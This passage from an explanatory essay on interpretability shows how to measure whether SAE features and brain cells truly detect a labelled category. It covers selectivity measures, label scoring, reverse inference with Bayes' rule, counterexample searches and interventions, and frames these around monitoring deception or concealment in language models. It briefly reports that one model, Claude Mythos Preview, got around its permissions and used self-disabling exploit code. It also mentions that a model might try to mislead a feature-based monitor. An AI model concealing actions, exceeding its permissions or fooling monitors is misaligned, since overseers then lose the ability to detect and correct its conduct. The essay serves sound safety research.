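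Because the index uses only averages, it does not show how far the responses to faces and to objects overlap. The measure d′ ("d-prime") takes the overlap into account by dividing the difference between the averages by the spread of the responses:

d′ = (*a* − *b*) / √(½(σ*a*² + σ*b*²))

Here σ*a* and σ*b* are the standard deviations of the responses to the category and to everything else. If both standard deviations are 10, averages of 30 and 10 give a d′ of 2. If both are 40, the same averages give a d′ of 0.5. The index is 0.5 in both cases. Cohen's d, which is common in psychology and medicine, is almost the same as d′ but weights each group's spread by the size of the group.

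Values of d′ for cells in face patches vary widely. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* reports averages between 1.46 and 3.71 for units in the face patches of four monkeys, and an average of 0.15 for units in the primary visual cortex of a fifth. Shi and colleagues set the threshold for calling a cell face-selective at a peak d′ of 0.2. If the responses follow bell curves of equal width, a cell at that threshold responds more to a random face than to a random object only about 56% of the time.

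That percentage is called the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a random member of the category produces a higher response than a random non-member, counting ties as half. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

Precision and recall require a threshold above which the unit counts as firing. Precision is the share of firings that come from the category, and recall is the share of the category's members on which the unit fires. Unlike the index, d′ and AUROC, precision depends on how common the category is. The table shows four of these measures for three made-up units when the category accounts for 1 in 1,000 inputs.

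| Unit | Index | d′ | AUROC | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: responds at 10 to a tenth of the category and never to anything else | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 100% |
| B: averages 110 for the category and 100 for everything else, with a standard deviation of 1 | 0.05 | 10 | 1.00 | Over 99.9% |
| C: responds at 1 to 90% of the category and to 1% of everything else | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.95 | 8% |

Unit A has a perfect index and perfect precision even though it misses nine tenths of its category. Unit B detects its category almost flawlessly, but its index is close to zero because it is always very active. Both papers that use the index subtract resting activity first, which would raise B's index if most of its activity is resting activity. Unit C does well on three measures, but 11 of every 12 firings are false alarms.

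Unit A also shows how much Cohen's d can differ from d′. Both are 0.47 if the two groups are the same size. For the same unit with 999 non-members for every member, the many zeros shrink the weighted spread and Cohen's d rises to about 10.5, while d′ stays at 0.47.

### Supposed object detectors

Disagreements between measures have misled researchers before. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues called a unit in an image-recognition network an object detector if more than three quarters of the 60 images that most activated it showed the same kind of object. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues scored units with a version of the selectivity index and found that high-scoring units were not especially important to a network's performance. The groups seemed to disagree about whether object detectors matter, but they had used different measures of selectivity.

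In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied these measures and several others to the same AlexNet units, using 721,536 images that the network had classified correctly. One unit looked like a detector for monarch butterflies. Monarchs made up 59 of its top 60 images, and its index was 0.92. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and the unit did not respond at all to another 72. At the threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, about 99% of the images that activated the unit showed something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to some unknown visual property that is more common in monarchs than in other categories.

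Some of these figures make the unit look less selective than it is. No set of 60 images could contain more than 5% of the monarchs. Monarchs were also so rare that if a unit responded to all of them and to just 2% of the other images, about 92% of its responses would still be to other images. But Gale and colleagues also found low selectivity with a measure that is harder to dismiss. For each unit, they calculated the share of a category's images that produced stronger responses than every image outside the category. The highest share for any unit was 8%.

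They also found an index above 0.9 in about two thirds of the units they examined in one late layer, probably because such units are inactive on most images (the butterfly unit was inactive on 83%), so *b* is close to zero and the index is close to 1. SAE features are inactive on nearly all inputs by design, so a high index is weak evidence that an SAE feature is a good detector.

Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, tested how well the measures agree in a network trained to recognise both faces and objects. The index classified up to 20% of the units in a layer as face-selective, while d′ and two statistical tests classified at most 3%. For kernels, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern at different places in an image, d′ classified the most as face-selective, up to 35%.

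The cut-offs explain part of this, but the measures also ranked the kernels differently. When Lado and Dobs compared these rankings with one based on silencing kernels, the index came closest, with an absolute correlation of only 0.29. Yet a classifier could identify individual faces about equally well from the kernels each measure selected. Any of the measures will therefore find some units that carry information about faces, but they differ widely on how many there are and which matter most.

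All of these measures also depend on which inputs the researchers tried. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, discuss a well-known human brain cell that responded selectively to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The experimenters showed the patient only about 100 images. By one later estimate, 50 to 150 other images would also have made the cell fire.

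### How SAE features get their labels

Researchers usually have language models write the labels for SAE features and score them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used a typical procedure:

1. Run the model on a large body of text and collect up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly.
2. Give these passages to a language model and ask for a short description, such as "sentiment terms".
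3. Put together a test set of 50 passages that activate the feature, at various strengths, and 50 random passages that do not.
4. Give the description to a second language model and ask it to predict which of the 100 passages activate the feature.
5. Use the share of correct predictions as the label's score.

This kind of scoring is called detection. In a variant called fuzzing, the second model predicts whether the marked words in a passage activate the feature. In simulation, it predicts how strongly each word activates the feature, and the score is the correlation between its predictions and the real activations. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a description can name the right words but not the contexts in which they activate the feature. Such a description can score well on fuzzing and less well on detection, so it helps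 to use both.

Detection mostly tests the response claim. Take again a feature that responds to file deletion but is labeled "concealment". Suppose 40 of the 50 activating passages happen to involve hiding something, and none of the 50 random passages do. A model that relies on the label will classify 40 of the activating passages and all 50 random ones correctly, scoring 90% even though the label is wrong. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) found that automatic descriptions tend to be too broad. It tests them against inactive sentences chosen to resemble the active ones.

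Detection only partly tests even the response claim, because researchers choose the passages according to whether the feature fired. They learn how often the label fits when the feature fires, but not how often the feature misses passages that fit the label. To find that out, they would have to collect cases of concealment some other way and count how many activate the feature.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, came close to this. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it to write 10 similar ones, and checked how many of the new passages also activated the feature. Among 1,347 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. The quality of the new passages doesn't explain these failures, because human judges rated 79%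 of the passages that failed to activate a feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

About 6% of these well-labelled features missed at least half of the similar passages. The share among all features may differ, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude most of their sample, including features that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples. A feature for a rare kind of misconduct could easily be among those. Tian and colleagues also found that larger SAEs had lower average sensitivity. One known cause of misses is that a general feature, such as one for mathematics, can fail to fire when a more specific one, such as one for algebra, fires instead. A general concealment feature might likewise fail to fire when a feature for deleting logs fires.

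Labels based only on the strongest examples can also be wrong about weaker ones. The butterfly unit's top 60 images were nearly all monarchs, but most images that activated it less strongly were not. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) reduces this problem in scoring by drawing activating examples evenly from ten bands of activation strength. Sampling this way would also help when writing the label.

### How much a label's score means

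A single score is also unreliable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features repeatedly, changing one part of the procedure at a time. Rewording a description usually made little difference, except to fuzzing scores, but drawing new random examples from the same texts changed the scores a lot. On detection, simulation and a fourth measure, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as chance would predict, or less. Average scores over many features stayed fairly stable, which hid the problem. A high score for one concealment feature may therefore depend a good deal on which examples were drawn.

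Another weakness is that many features can share one label. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that human experts had labelled and found only 235 different labels. "Plural nouns" alone covered 101 features. Some repetition is expected because the features came from two models and many layers, and a model may well carry the same information from one layer to the next. But notes attached to some of these labels show that the features differed. For example, one fired in algebra contexts, and others predicted the words "are" and "were". Detection cannot reveal these differences, because "plural nouns" can predict the activity of all these features equally well. Anyone who refers to "the concealment feature" should first check how many features have that label and whether they fire on the same inputs.

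*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns that looking at top examples often produces plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions. Labelling the features of a network that has learned nothing can test how serious this problem is. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models of various sizes and on copies with randomised parameters, then labelled and scored 100 features from each SAE. In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. The scoring method can detect a failure, since scores fell nearly to chance when Heap and colleagues replaced the input for every word with fresh noise each time the word appeared.

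A random network receives different inputs for different words and passes some of that difference on, even though it has no concept of concealment. Heap and colleagues found that features from the random models tended to fire on one word or a few. In the trained models, features from later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests that they were more abstract. A label in a random network can therefore be accurate, as when a feature labelled "the word 'quietly'" fires on exactly that word. The experiment shows that a high label score is not evidence that the model learned the feature, let alone that the feature represents anything as abstract as concealment.

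Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison using a trained language model and partly random SAEs. In one version, they kept each direction in the SAE's dictionary close to its random starting point throughout training. Labels for this SAE's features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for those of an ordinary SAE.

This result is less damaging than it sounds. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could still be learned. More importantly, labels describe when a feature fires. That depends on the encoder, a separate set of weights that the SAE was free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. That is still a lot for features with random weights, but far below a trained SAE. They describe their findings as a criticism of current evaluation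 methods, not a verdict against SAEs.

### From a firing to a conclusion

Concluding that a model is being deceptive because a deception feature fired is reasoning backwards from a signal to its cause. Brain researchers call this reverse inference. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack complained that it had become an epidemic. One team, for example, had concluded that rats find suckling their pups more rewarding than cocaine, because suckling produced more activity in the striatum, which other studies had linked to reward.

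Other things can activate the same area, so the inference is not logically valid, but the activity can still be evidence. Bayes' rule gives its strength. If D is the event that the model is being deceptive and F is the event that the feature fires, then

odds of D after a firing = odds of D before × P(F | D) / P(F | not D)

The hit rate, P(F | D), is the chance that the feature fires when the model is deceptive, and the false-alarm rate, P(F | not D), is the chance that it fires when the model is not deceptive.

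Poldrack estimated the ratio of these rates for Broca's area, a region known for its role in language. In a database of brain-imaging results, the area was active in 166 of 869 comparisons that involved language (19%) and in 199 of 2,353 that did not (8.5%). The ratio is about 2.3, so if the chance that language is involved starts at 50%, activity there raises it to 69%. By a common convention, a ratio below 3 is weak evidence. Smaller regions had higher ratios. The ratio was 4.5 for a cube 4 millimetres wide at the same spot and 1.7 for one 40 millimetres wide.

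Suppose that a deception feature is much better than this. It fires in 90% of deceptive cases and in 1% of others, which gives a ratio of 90. Suppose also that 1 case in 1,000 is deceptive. In 100,000 cases, the expected numbers are:

| | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Feature fires | 90 | 999 |
| Feature is silent | 10 | 98,901 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 firings, about 8%, come from deceptive cases. That rate is high enough to make firings useful for choosing which cases a person should check, but too low to conclude from one firing that the model deceived anyone in that case.

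Reducing false alarms helps far more than catching every deceptive case. If the feature fired on every deceptive case but the number of false alarms stayed the same, still only about 9% of firings would be on deceptive cases. If the false-alarm rate instead fell to 0.01%, there would be about 10 false alarms alongside the 90 hits, so about 90% of firings would be on deceptive cases.

A case is also less likely to be deceptive if the feature doesn't fire. In the original example, the feature doesn't fire in 98,911 cases, and 10 of these are deceptive, or about 1 in 9,900. That is a tenfold reduction from 1 in 1,000, but most cases were honest to begin with, and the feature still misses a tenth of the deceptive ones.

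If a feature does not fire in any of *n* randomly chosen honest cases, researchers can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below 0.01%, they would need about 30,000 honest cases with no firings. The 50 inactive passages in the labelling procedure do not help, because the researchers chose them for being inactive.

Looking at many features at once makes false alarms more likely. Suppose 50 features have labels related to deception, and each fires independently in 1% of honest cases. At least one will fire in about 40% of honest cases. Even if at least one also fires in every deceptive case, such a firing is only about 2.5 times as likely in a deceptive case as in an honest one, roughly the ratio Poldrack found for Broca's area. Similarly, a feature that fires on ten neighbouring words does not provide ten independent pieces of evidence.

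All these calculations assume that the new cases resemble the ones used to estimate the rates. Researchers might, for instance, measure the hit rate on lies that they told a model to tell. If the feature fires in only 30% of the cases in which a model deceives on its own initiative, about 3% of firings indicate deception instead of 8%. Silence then provides little reassurance, because about 1 silent case in 1,400 is deceptive, compared with 1 in 1,000 among all cases. The rate of deception can also change. If 1 case in 10 is deceptive, as might happen in a test designed to tempt the model, about 91% of firings indicate deception with the original hit rate.

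The false-alarm rate may also be much higher for the kind of case at issue than in general. Claude Mythos Preview's exploit was code that disabled itself after running, so it should be compared with innocent code that cleans up after itself, not with ordinary conversations. Suppose a concealment feature fires on 20% of such innocent code and on 90% of code meant to hide something. The ratio is then only 4.5. Someone who gave concealment a 1 in 1,000 chance before seeing the feature fire should now put it at about 0.4%. But someone who had read the transcript, noticed that the model had got around its permissions, and already thought the chances were even should now put it at about 82%.

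## Looking for counterexamples to a label

Innocent code that cleans up after itself can help estimate a feature's false-alarm rate. The feature's response to this code is also evidence about the content claim, because the code deletes files without concealing anything. Testing that claim takes more inputs of this kind, in which either the category or a correlate is present without the other.

### Four steps

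1. List the correlates. Note everything else that the strongest activating inputs share, such as particular words, format, subject and tone.
2. Build inputs that have a correlate but do not belong to the category.
3. Build inputs that belong to the category but lack the correlate.
4. Search automatically for inputs outside the category that activate the feature strongly. This can turn up correlates that nobody thought to list.

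The list should also include related topics, which for concealment might be privacy, encryption and surprise parties. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) tested SAE features from the language model Llama 3.1 and found it difficult to tell features with similar themes apart.

The second and third steps fill in the middle rows of the table below, which shows made-up activations for three features that could all be labeled "concealment".

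| Input | Tracks concealment | Tracks deletion | Responds to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that hides a change by deleting a log | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Code that hides a change by rewriting a log | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Code that openly deletes temporary files | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Code that does neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A comparison that uses only the top and bottom rows cannot distinguish the three features.

### Places and fine detail

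The PPA, the place-selective region, resembles the last column. *The "Parahippocampal Place Area" Responds Preferentially to High Spatial Frequencies* (Rajimehr, Devaney and colleagues, 2011) describes an accidental finding from scans of people looking at simple shapes. A cube activated the PPA much more than a sphere with the same volume, surface and lighting. A cube's edges give its image more power at high spatial frequencies, which means more fine detail. Photographs of places also tend to have more fine detail than photographs of faces.

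They then tested fine detail separately from places. The PPA responded more to checkerboards filtered to keep only fine detail than to ordinary checkerboards. Filtering photographs of faces in the same way nearly doubled the PPA's response, even though it cut their contrast to about a quarter of the original. Faces with only fine detail activated the PPA about as much as places with only coarse detail. Among ordinary scenes, those with more fine detail produced a stronger response.

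At least part of the PPA's response to places is therefore a response to a correlate. It is hard to say how large a part because, as Rajimehr and colleagues point out, there is no common scale for comparing fine detail with "placeness". They offer two interpretations. Edges and borders help an animal find its way, so sensitivity to them could be part of how the region processes places. Alternatively, a better description of the visual feature might eventually account for the whole response. Spatial frequency alone did not explain all the differences among their cubes and spheres.

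Evidence from the third step favours the first interpretation. Category-selective regions of visual cortex are active during tasks such as navigation and reading even when there is nothing to see, including in people blind from birth. Visual features cannot explain those responses, so the regions must be connected to the category by more than how its members look. The response to a photograph might still depend on visual features rather than on recognising a place, since a region with millions of cells could respond to both.

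### Illusory faces

People often see faces in everyday objects. Sharma, Vinken and colleagues (2024), in *Face cells encode object parts more than facial configuration of illusory faces*, showed eight macaques 100 pictures of such objects and 100 pictures of the same kinds of object without an illusory face, while recording from many sites in central and anterior inferotemporal cortex. Sites that strongly preferred real faces also preferred illusory ones, but less strongly. The average d′ for illusory faces was 0.30 at the central sites and 0.53 at the anterior sites.

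People's ratings of how easily they could see a face in each picture explained almost none of the differences in the cells' responses, about 0% in the central part and 2% in the anterior part. So the cells don't seem to respond to whatever looks like a face.

Sharma and colleagues cut each picture into quarters and shuffled them, which kept the parts but destroyed the arrangement. People's average rating fell from 7.2 to 1.8 out of 10. Among people who said they had never mentally reassembled the pieces, the ratings kept 15% of their original ability to distinguish these pictures from the controls, measured by d′. The cells kept 37% in the central part and 57% in the anterior part. The quarters containing the "eyes" are pieces of an object when seen on their own, but they preserved 75% and 78% of the cells' selectivity, compared with about 16% for people's ratings.

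People see an illusory face only when the parts are arranged in the right way, but the cells respond mostly to the parts themselves. A model fitted only to responses to ordinary objects predicted how much each site would prefer the illusory faces (correlations of 0.71 and 0.76), in line with what Vinken and colleagues found for real faces. The arrangement may matter more for real faces, since earlier studies found that scrambling them considerably reduces face-cell responses. The comparison is also between monkeys' cells and people's judgments, and monkeys may not see these pictures as people do.

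### Where a face ought to be

Most experiments show one object at a time, so they can miss a correlate that affects the response only in context. Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone (2020), in *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, instead showed two macaques large photographs of whole scenes. They moved the photographs so that different parts fell within the small area of the visual field to which the recorded face cells responded.

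The cells fired for people whose faces were hidden behind an object or under a mask, basket or paper bag, but about 30 to 40 milliseconds later than for visible faces. In photographs edited to show the same object twice, once on top of a body and once elsewhere, the cells responded more to the object on the body. When shown headless bodies in eight orientations, they responded most if the spot where the head should have been fell within their receptive fields.

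A person with a paper bag over their head still has a face, but none of its visual features are visible, so the cells' response to the bag supports the label "face" over a label such as "round with dark spots". The cells also respond to an object pasted onto a body, which counts against the label "face" because the object is not a face. Both results would fit the label "a face is probably here". Arcaro and colleagues propose that the cells learn this from experience, because bodies nearly always come with faces.

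The body made no difference when a face was clearly visible, so adding bodies to ordinary pictures of faces, or removing them, would not have revealed this correlate. Earlier studies missed it because they showed bodies in the centre of the cells' receptive fields, where the cells hardly respond to them. A test on language models could miss a correlate in the same way, so it should place the suspected correlate in several contexts, including some where it is unclear whether the category is present.

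### Searching for strong activators

All these tests required someone to think of a correlate or come across one. An automatic search can test far more inputs than a person could choose.

In *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) stated in advance that the usual label for the FFA would be in doubt if any of the images that activate the region most strongly were not faces. No one can show millions of images to a person in a scanner, so they built a model to predict responses. They measured four people's responses to 185 photographs, showing each photograph at least 20 times, and used the features of an image-recognition network to predict each region's average response. For a person and photographs the model had not been fitted to, its predictions correlated with the measured responses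 at 0.82 on average.

They then ran about 3.5 million photographs through the model and inspected the 5,000 with the highest predicted responses for each region. Every one belonged to the expected category. When they removed an entire database of faces from the search, the top photographs for the FFA still all contained faces. A second network generated images to produce even higher predicted responses, and these were also recognisable members of the expected category.

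To check that the search could find counterexamples, they repeated it on AlexNet units that had passed an ordinary test of face selectivity. For those units, 85% of the top images were not faces.

This is good evidence that nothing in ordinary photographs activates the FFA more than faces do. It is weaker evidence for the content claim, because ordinary photographs rarely separate a face from its parts. A region that responded to eyes and noses would also pass the test, and Ratan Murty and colleagues found that these were the main parts of a face driving the predicted response. The responses also came from a model, which they expected to be inaccurate for line drawings and for faces that can be recognised only from context.

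The label also leaves out most of what determines how strongly a region responds. For images within each region's preferred category, the model's predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.50 on average. Predictions by professors who study these regions correlated at 0.17, and ordinary people's ratings of how well each image represented the category correlated at 0.03.

Bardon, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Face neurons encode nonsemantic features*, used real cells in the search instead of a model. Their program, XDream, worked as follows:

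1. An image generator produces a set of pictures that look like noise.
2. A monkey sees the pictures while electrodes record how strongly a cell, or a small group of cells, fires for each.
3. The program keeps the pictures that produced the most firing, combines and varies them, and generates a new set.
4. It repeats the last two steps over many generations.

The generator could also produce images that don't look like real objects. The main analysis used 39 images evolved for face cells and 47 evolved for cells that did not prefer faces. Images evolved for face cells activated them about as strongly as real faces did, and sometimes more. In one case, human faces produced an average of 26 spikes per second above the resting rate, other objects produced 4 below it, and the evolved images produced 64 above it.

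Bardon and colleagues then ran six online experiments in which they asked people about the pictures. Because the generator cannot produce realistic photographs, they also had it redraw photographs of faces as closely as it could. The table gives the results of the two most direct questions.

| Images | People who said there was a face | Average "faceness" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of faces | 94% | 4.9 |
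| Photographs of faces redrawn by the generator | 84% | 3.1 |
| Images evolved for face cells | 19% | 1.6 |
| Images evolved for other cells | 11% | 1.4 |
| Photographs of other objects | 5% | 1.2 |

The redrawn faces show that the generator's style does not explain why people didn't see faces in the evolved images. Less direct questions did reveal some resemblance. When "face" was one of five options, people chose it for 44% of the time for images evolved for face cells and 27% of the time for images evolved for other cells. When people could answer with any word, the most common answer for the face-cell images was "monkey", at 14%.

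That answer raises the possibility that the images look like faces to a monkey. Bardon and colleagues cannot rule this out, but people gave photographs of monkey faces average ratings of at least 3, so the evolved images were not simply pictures of monkey faces. Bardon and colleagues also measured only how much the cells fired, so the images might excite face cells without triggering the later change of code that Shi and colleagues found for faces.

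The label "face" had seemed to fit ordinary pictures fairly well. The face cells tended to fire more for pictures that people found more face-like (an average correlation of 0.44), and this held even among pictures of things other than faces. Only the search produced pictures that activated the cells strongly without looking like faces.

These results are compatible with those of Ratan Murty and colleagues, who studied the average response of a whole region to realistic images. Suppose each cell responds to a different feature that is common in faces. A researcher could then construct a strange image that has one cell's feature and little else. But a face has nearly all the features at once, so the average over many cells may still be highest for faces. So a label could be accurate for a group of features even if it is wrong for each feature in the group.

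### Features labelled "reasoning"

Researchers have used SAEs to look for features that represent reasoning in language models. They usually compare text in which a model works through a problem step by step with other text, and pick the features that differ most. But step-by-step text also has a characteristic vocabulary, with words such as "wait", "therefore" and "let's". Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, tested whether these features track reasoning or its vocabulary. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three criteria:

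- **Specificity.** It activates reliably on text that involves reasoning and much less on other text.
- **No spurious correlation.** It does not activate on other text merely because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- **Invariance.** Its activation stays about the same when someone rewrites the reasoning in different words without changing the logic.

To find candidates, they took 1,000 passages of reasoning and 1,000 passages of general web text, each up to 64 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They recorded each feature's highest activation in each passage, ranked the features by Cohen's d, and kept the top 100, usually out of 16,384. Their average d was between 0.68 and 1.04 in the main experiments, so their activations did differ between the two kinds of text.

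Two sets of reasoning text, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions, shared only 11 to 32 of their top 100 features in six comparisons on Gemma 3 models. This was the first sign that the label might be wrong, because features that tracked reasoning in general should have appeared in both top 100s more often.

To test for spurious correlation, Ma and colleagues found the words on which each feature fired most strongly and inserted a few of them into ordinary web text. They typically added three tokens to a 64-token passage, for example by putting "Wait" and two similar words at the start. They tried eight ways of inserting words, comparing 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones, and classified each feature by the largest effect. The third column of the table gives the chance, at each threshold, that a random altered passage activates the feature more than a random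 unaltered one, assuming that activations in both groups follow bell curves of equal width. The last column covers the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset.

| Class | Cohen's d | Chance at the lower threshold | Share of the 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 71% | 23–66% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64% | 6–16% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56% | 14–25% |
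| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | – | 10–55% |

In the paper's main result, which combines the first three classes, inserting a few tokens significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the candidates. Ma and colleagues give this range for all 22 configurations they tested, but the figures for the eight outside the main experiments run from 43% to 96%.

The result varies widely by model, and the total includes small effects. In two older Gemma 2 models, only 1% to 8% of the candidates were strongly token-driven. Even when the effect is large, the inserted words may not fully reproduce the response to reasoning. In one configuration, inserting words raised the average activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 that real reasoning produced. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for real reasoning. The words seem to have activated some features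 very strongly on some passages, but left activation on many passages well below the level that reasoning produced.

Ma and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples for the features that inserted words did not activate. The model received examples of text that activated a feature and proposed what the feature might be detecting. It then wrote passages that fitted this proposal but contained no reasoning, and rewrote the original reasoning in a different style. A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half the highest level seen on the original reasoning examples. A rewritten passage counted if the feature's activation stayed below 5% of that level. The process stopped after ten rounds, or earlier if there were three counterexamples of each kind.

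One feature fired on a passage about sharing 17 sweets between children, in which the writer says "I should consider" and "I need to consider". It also fired on instructions for assembling a bookshelf with similar phrasing. It did not fire on a version of the sweets problem that did the same division without the word "I". The language model therefore described the feature as detecting someone narrating their next steps in the first person.

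Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining features in the main experiments this way, along with 117 features from three other models, and none met the criteria. In a small further test, they amplified each of the three top-ranked features in one model while it answered difficult questions. Its scores stayed the same or fell, in one case from 38% to 14% on a four-option multiple-choice science test. Guessing would score about 25%, so the drop to 14% suggests that the intervention disrupted the model's answers in some general way, and the result reveals little about what the feature represents.

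The counterexamples are strong evidence against many individual labels, but a total of zero out of 248 is harder to interpret. Ratan Murty and colleagues ran their test on AlexNet and showed that a feature could fail it. Ma and colleagues do not report checking the opposite, that a feature already known to track its category passes their test. A language model with several attempts at writing counterexamples might find some for almost any feature, and the same model also made the final classification.

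Some of the counterexamples depend on a narrow idea of reasoning too. Looking for the pre-drilled holes to work out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf is arguably a simple piece of reasoning. The rewritten sweets problem is a clearer counterexample because it plainly contains the same reasoning as the original.

### Why sparse features may favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect this kind of failure. Suppose the activation vector for a passage of reasoning has two parts:

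**h** = *a***v**₁ + *b***g**

The first part is a simple cue, such as the presence of "wait". It always lies along direction **v**₁, with strength *a*. The second part is everything else about the reasoning. It differs from passage to passage and is spread evenly over *n* other directions. The average squared length of **g** is 1, so the whole second part has an average squared length of *b*².

One common way to make an SAE use few directions is to choose the amounts *z*₁, *z*₂, … that minimise

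‖**h** − (*z*₁**v**₁ + *z*₂**v**₂ + …)‖² + λ(|*z*₁| + |*z*₂| + …)

The first term is the error in the description. The second is a penalty that grows with the amounts used, scaled by λ. If the directions are all at right angles, the best solution moves every amount towards zero by λ/2 and sets any amount smaller than that to exactly zero.

Suppose *b* = 1 and λ = 0.4, so that any amount below 0.2 disappears. A cue of strength 1 shrinks to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length, however complex the rest of the reasoning is. The second part loses much more, because its typical amount along each of *n* directions is only 1/√*n*. With 25 directions, the typical amount is 0.2, which is at the cut-off. With 225, it is about 0.07, so only amounts more than three times the typical size remain.

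The theorem puts an upper bound on the share of the second part's squared length that remains, on average:

share kept ≤ √(2/π) × e^(−*u*²/2) / *u*, where *u* = λ√*n* / (2*b*)

Here *u* is the cut-off divided by the typical amount. The proof also contains an exact formula for the share, which gives the values in the last column.

| Directions (*n*) | Typical amount | *u* | Upper bound on share kept | Exact share kept |
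|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 225 | 0.07 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep a fixed number of the largest amounts. In both cases the cue survives because it is concentrated in one direction, while the rest is spread too thinly to survive.

However, the argument assumes that the cue is the only thing all passages of reasoning have in common. If the model also had a stable direction for reasoning itself, the SAE could keep that direction as easily as it keeps the cue. The theorem explains why an SAE would miss a category that the model represents in a diffuse and varied way, but it does not show that the model represents reasoning that way. Ma and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for their experiments, and it does not cover how an SAE learns its directions.

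Concealment may have the same problem, depending on how models represent it. People can conceal things in many ways, and if a model has no direction common to all of them, an SAE may capture only frequent cues, such as the word "quietly" or a deleted log. Probes can also learn to rely on telltale text, though for different reasons.

### How strict the criteria should be

People would fail the criterion of no spurious correlation if researchers applied it to faces, because they easily see a face in an object that has none when two spots are arranged above a third. No one concludes from this that people lack the concept of a face, since people use such cues to spot faces quickly and can still recognise, on reflection, that a handbag does not have one.

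A feature that responds to a cue might play a similar part in a larger process. If the feature fails on a counterexample, its label overstates what it detects, but the model may still represent the category. Ma and colleagues accept that information about reasoning could be spread over many features, or that one feature could mix a cue with some aspect of reasoning.

A single counterexample is also not enough reason to reject a label. Someone who searches hard enough can probably find an input on which almost any detector fails, and a feature that fails only on bizarre inputs may still be reliable on ordinary ones. But we shouldn't dismiss every counterexample as a mistake by the feature. Three considerations help us decide how much a counterexample matters.

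The most important question about a counterexample is whether a simpler label explains it. "First-person narration of next steps" predicts that the sweets feature will fire on the original problem and the bookshelf instructions, but not on the rewritten problem. "Reasoning", at least on Ma and colleagues' definition, correctly predicts only that the feature will fire on the original problem. If one simple label predicts all the supposed mistakes as well as the successes, there is no reason to call them mistakes. Bardon and colleagues' evolved images are less informative here, because they show that "face" is not quite the right label for the cells but don't suggest a better one in words.

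A counterexample usually matters more if it is common where people will use the label. Innocent code often deletes its own temporary files, so a concealment feature that fires on such code will raise many false alarms. An input that only an optimiser would produce matters less for everyday monitoring, but it could matter a great deal if someone, or the model itself, were trying to mislead the monitor.

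Finally, the effort behind a search affects what its result means. Three counterexamples in five attempts weaken a label much more than three in 50,000. A search that finds nothing supports a label only if it was able to find counterexamples if they existed. Researchers can check this by running the search on a feature whose label they know to be wrong.

Researchers need to define the category before they look for counterexamples. People disagree even about what counts as a face. When Bardon and colleagues asked whether photographs of dogs contained a face, 39% of the answers were yes. Someone testing a concealment feature should therefore decide beforehand whether deleting a temporary file without mentioning it counts as concealment, and should have people who cannot see the feature's activations sort the test inputs.

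## Testing whether the system uses the signal

A feature could pass every test described so far and still have no effect on what the system does. To find out whether later processing relies on a feature, researchers have to change its activity and see what else changes.

### What interventions can show

Ablation removes a signal, so it tests whether the system needs that signal for some task. Brain damage and drugs that silence a patch of cortex for a few hours provide similar evidence. Stimulating brain cells with a weak current, or steering a model, adds to a signal, which tests whether extra activity is enough to push behaviour in a particular direction. The two methods can give different results. If a system has two copies of a signal, removing one may not affect its performance, even though adding to that copy would change its behaviour.

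Almost any large disturbance will change something, so both methods need comparisons.

| Comparison | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| Silence the same number of random units in the same layers, or add a random direction of the same length | Any disturbance of that size would have the same effect |
| Test other categories, such as bodies as well as faces | The intervention harms recognition in general |
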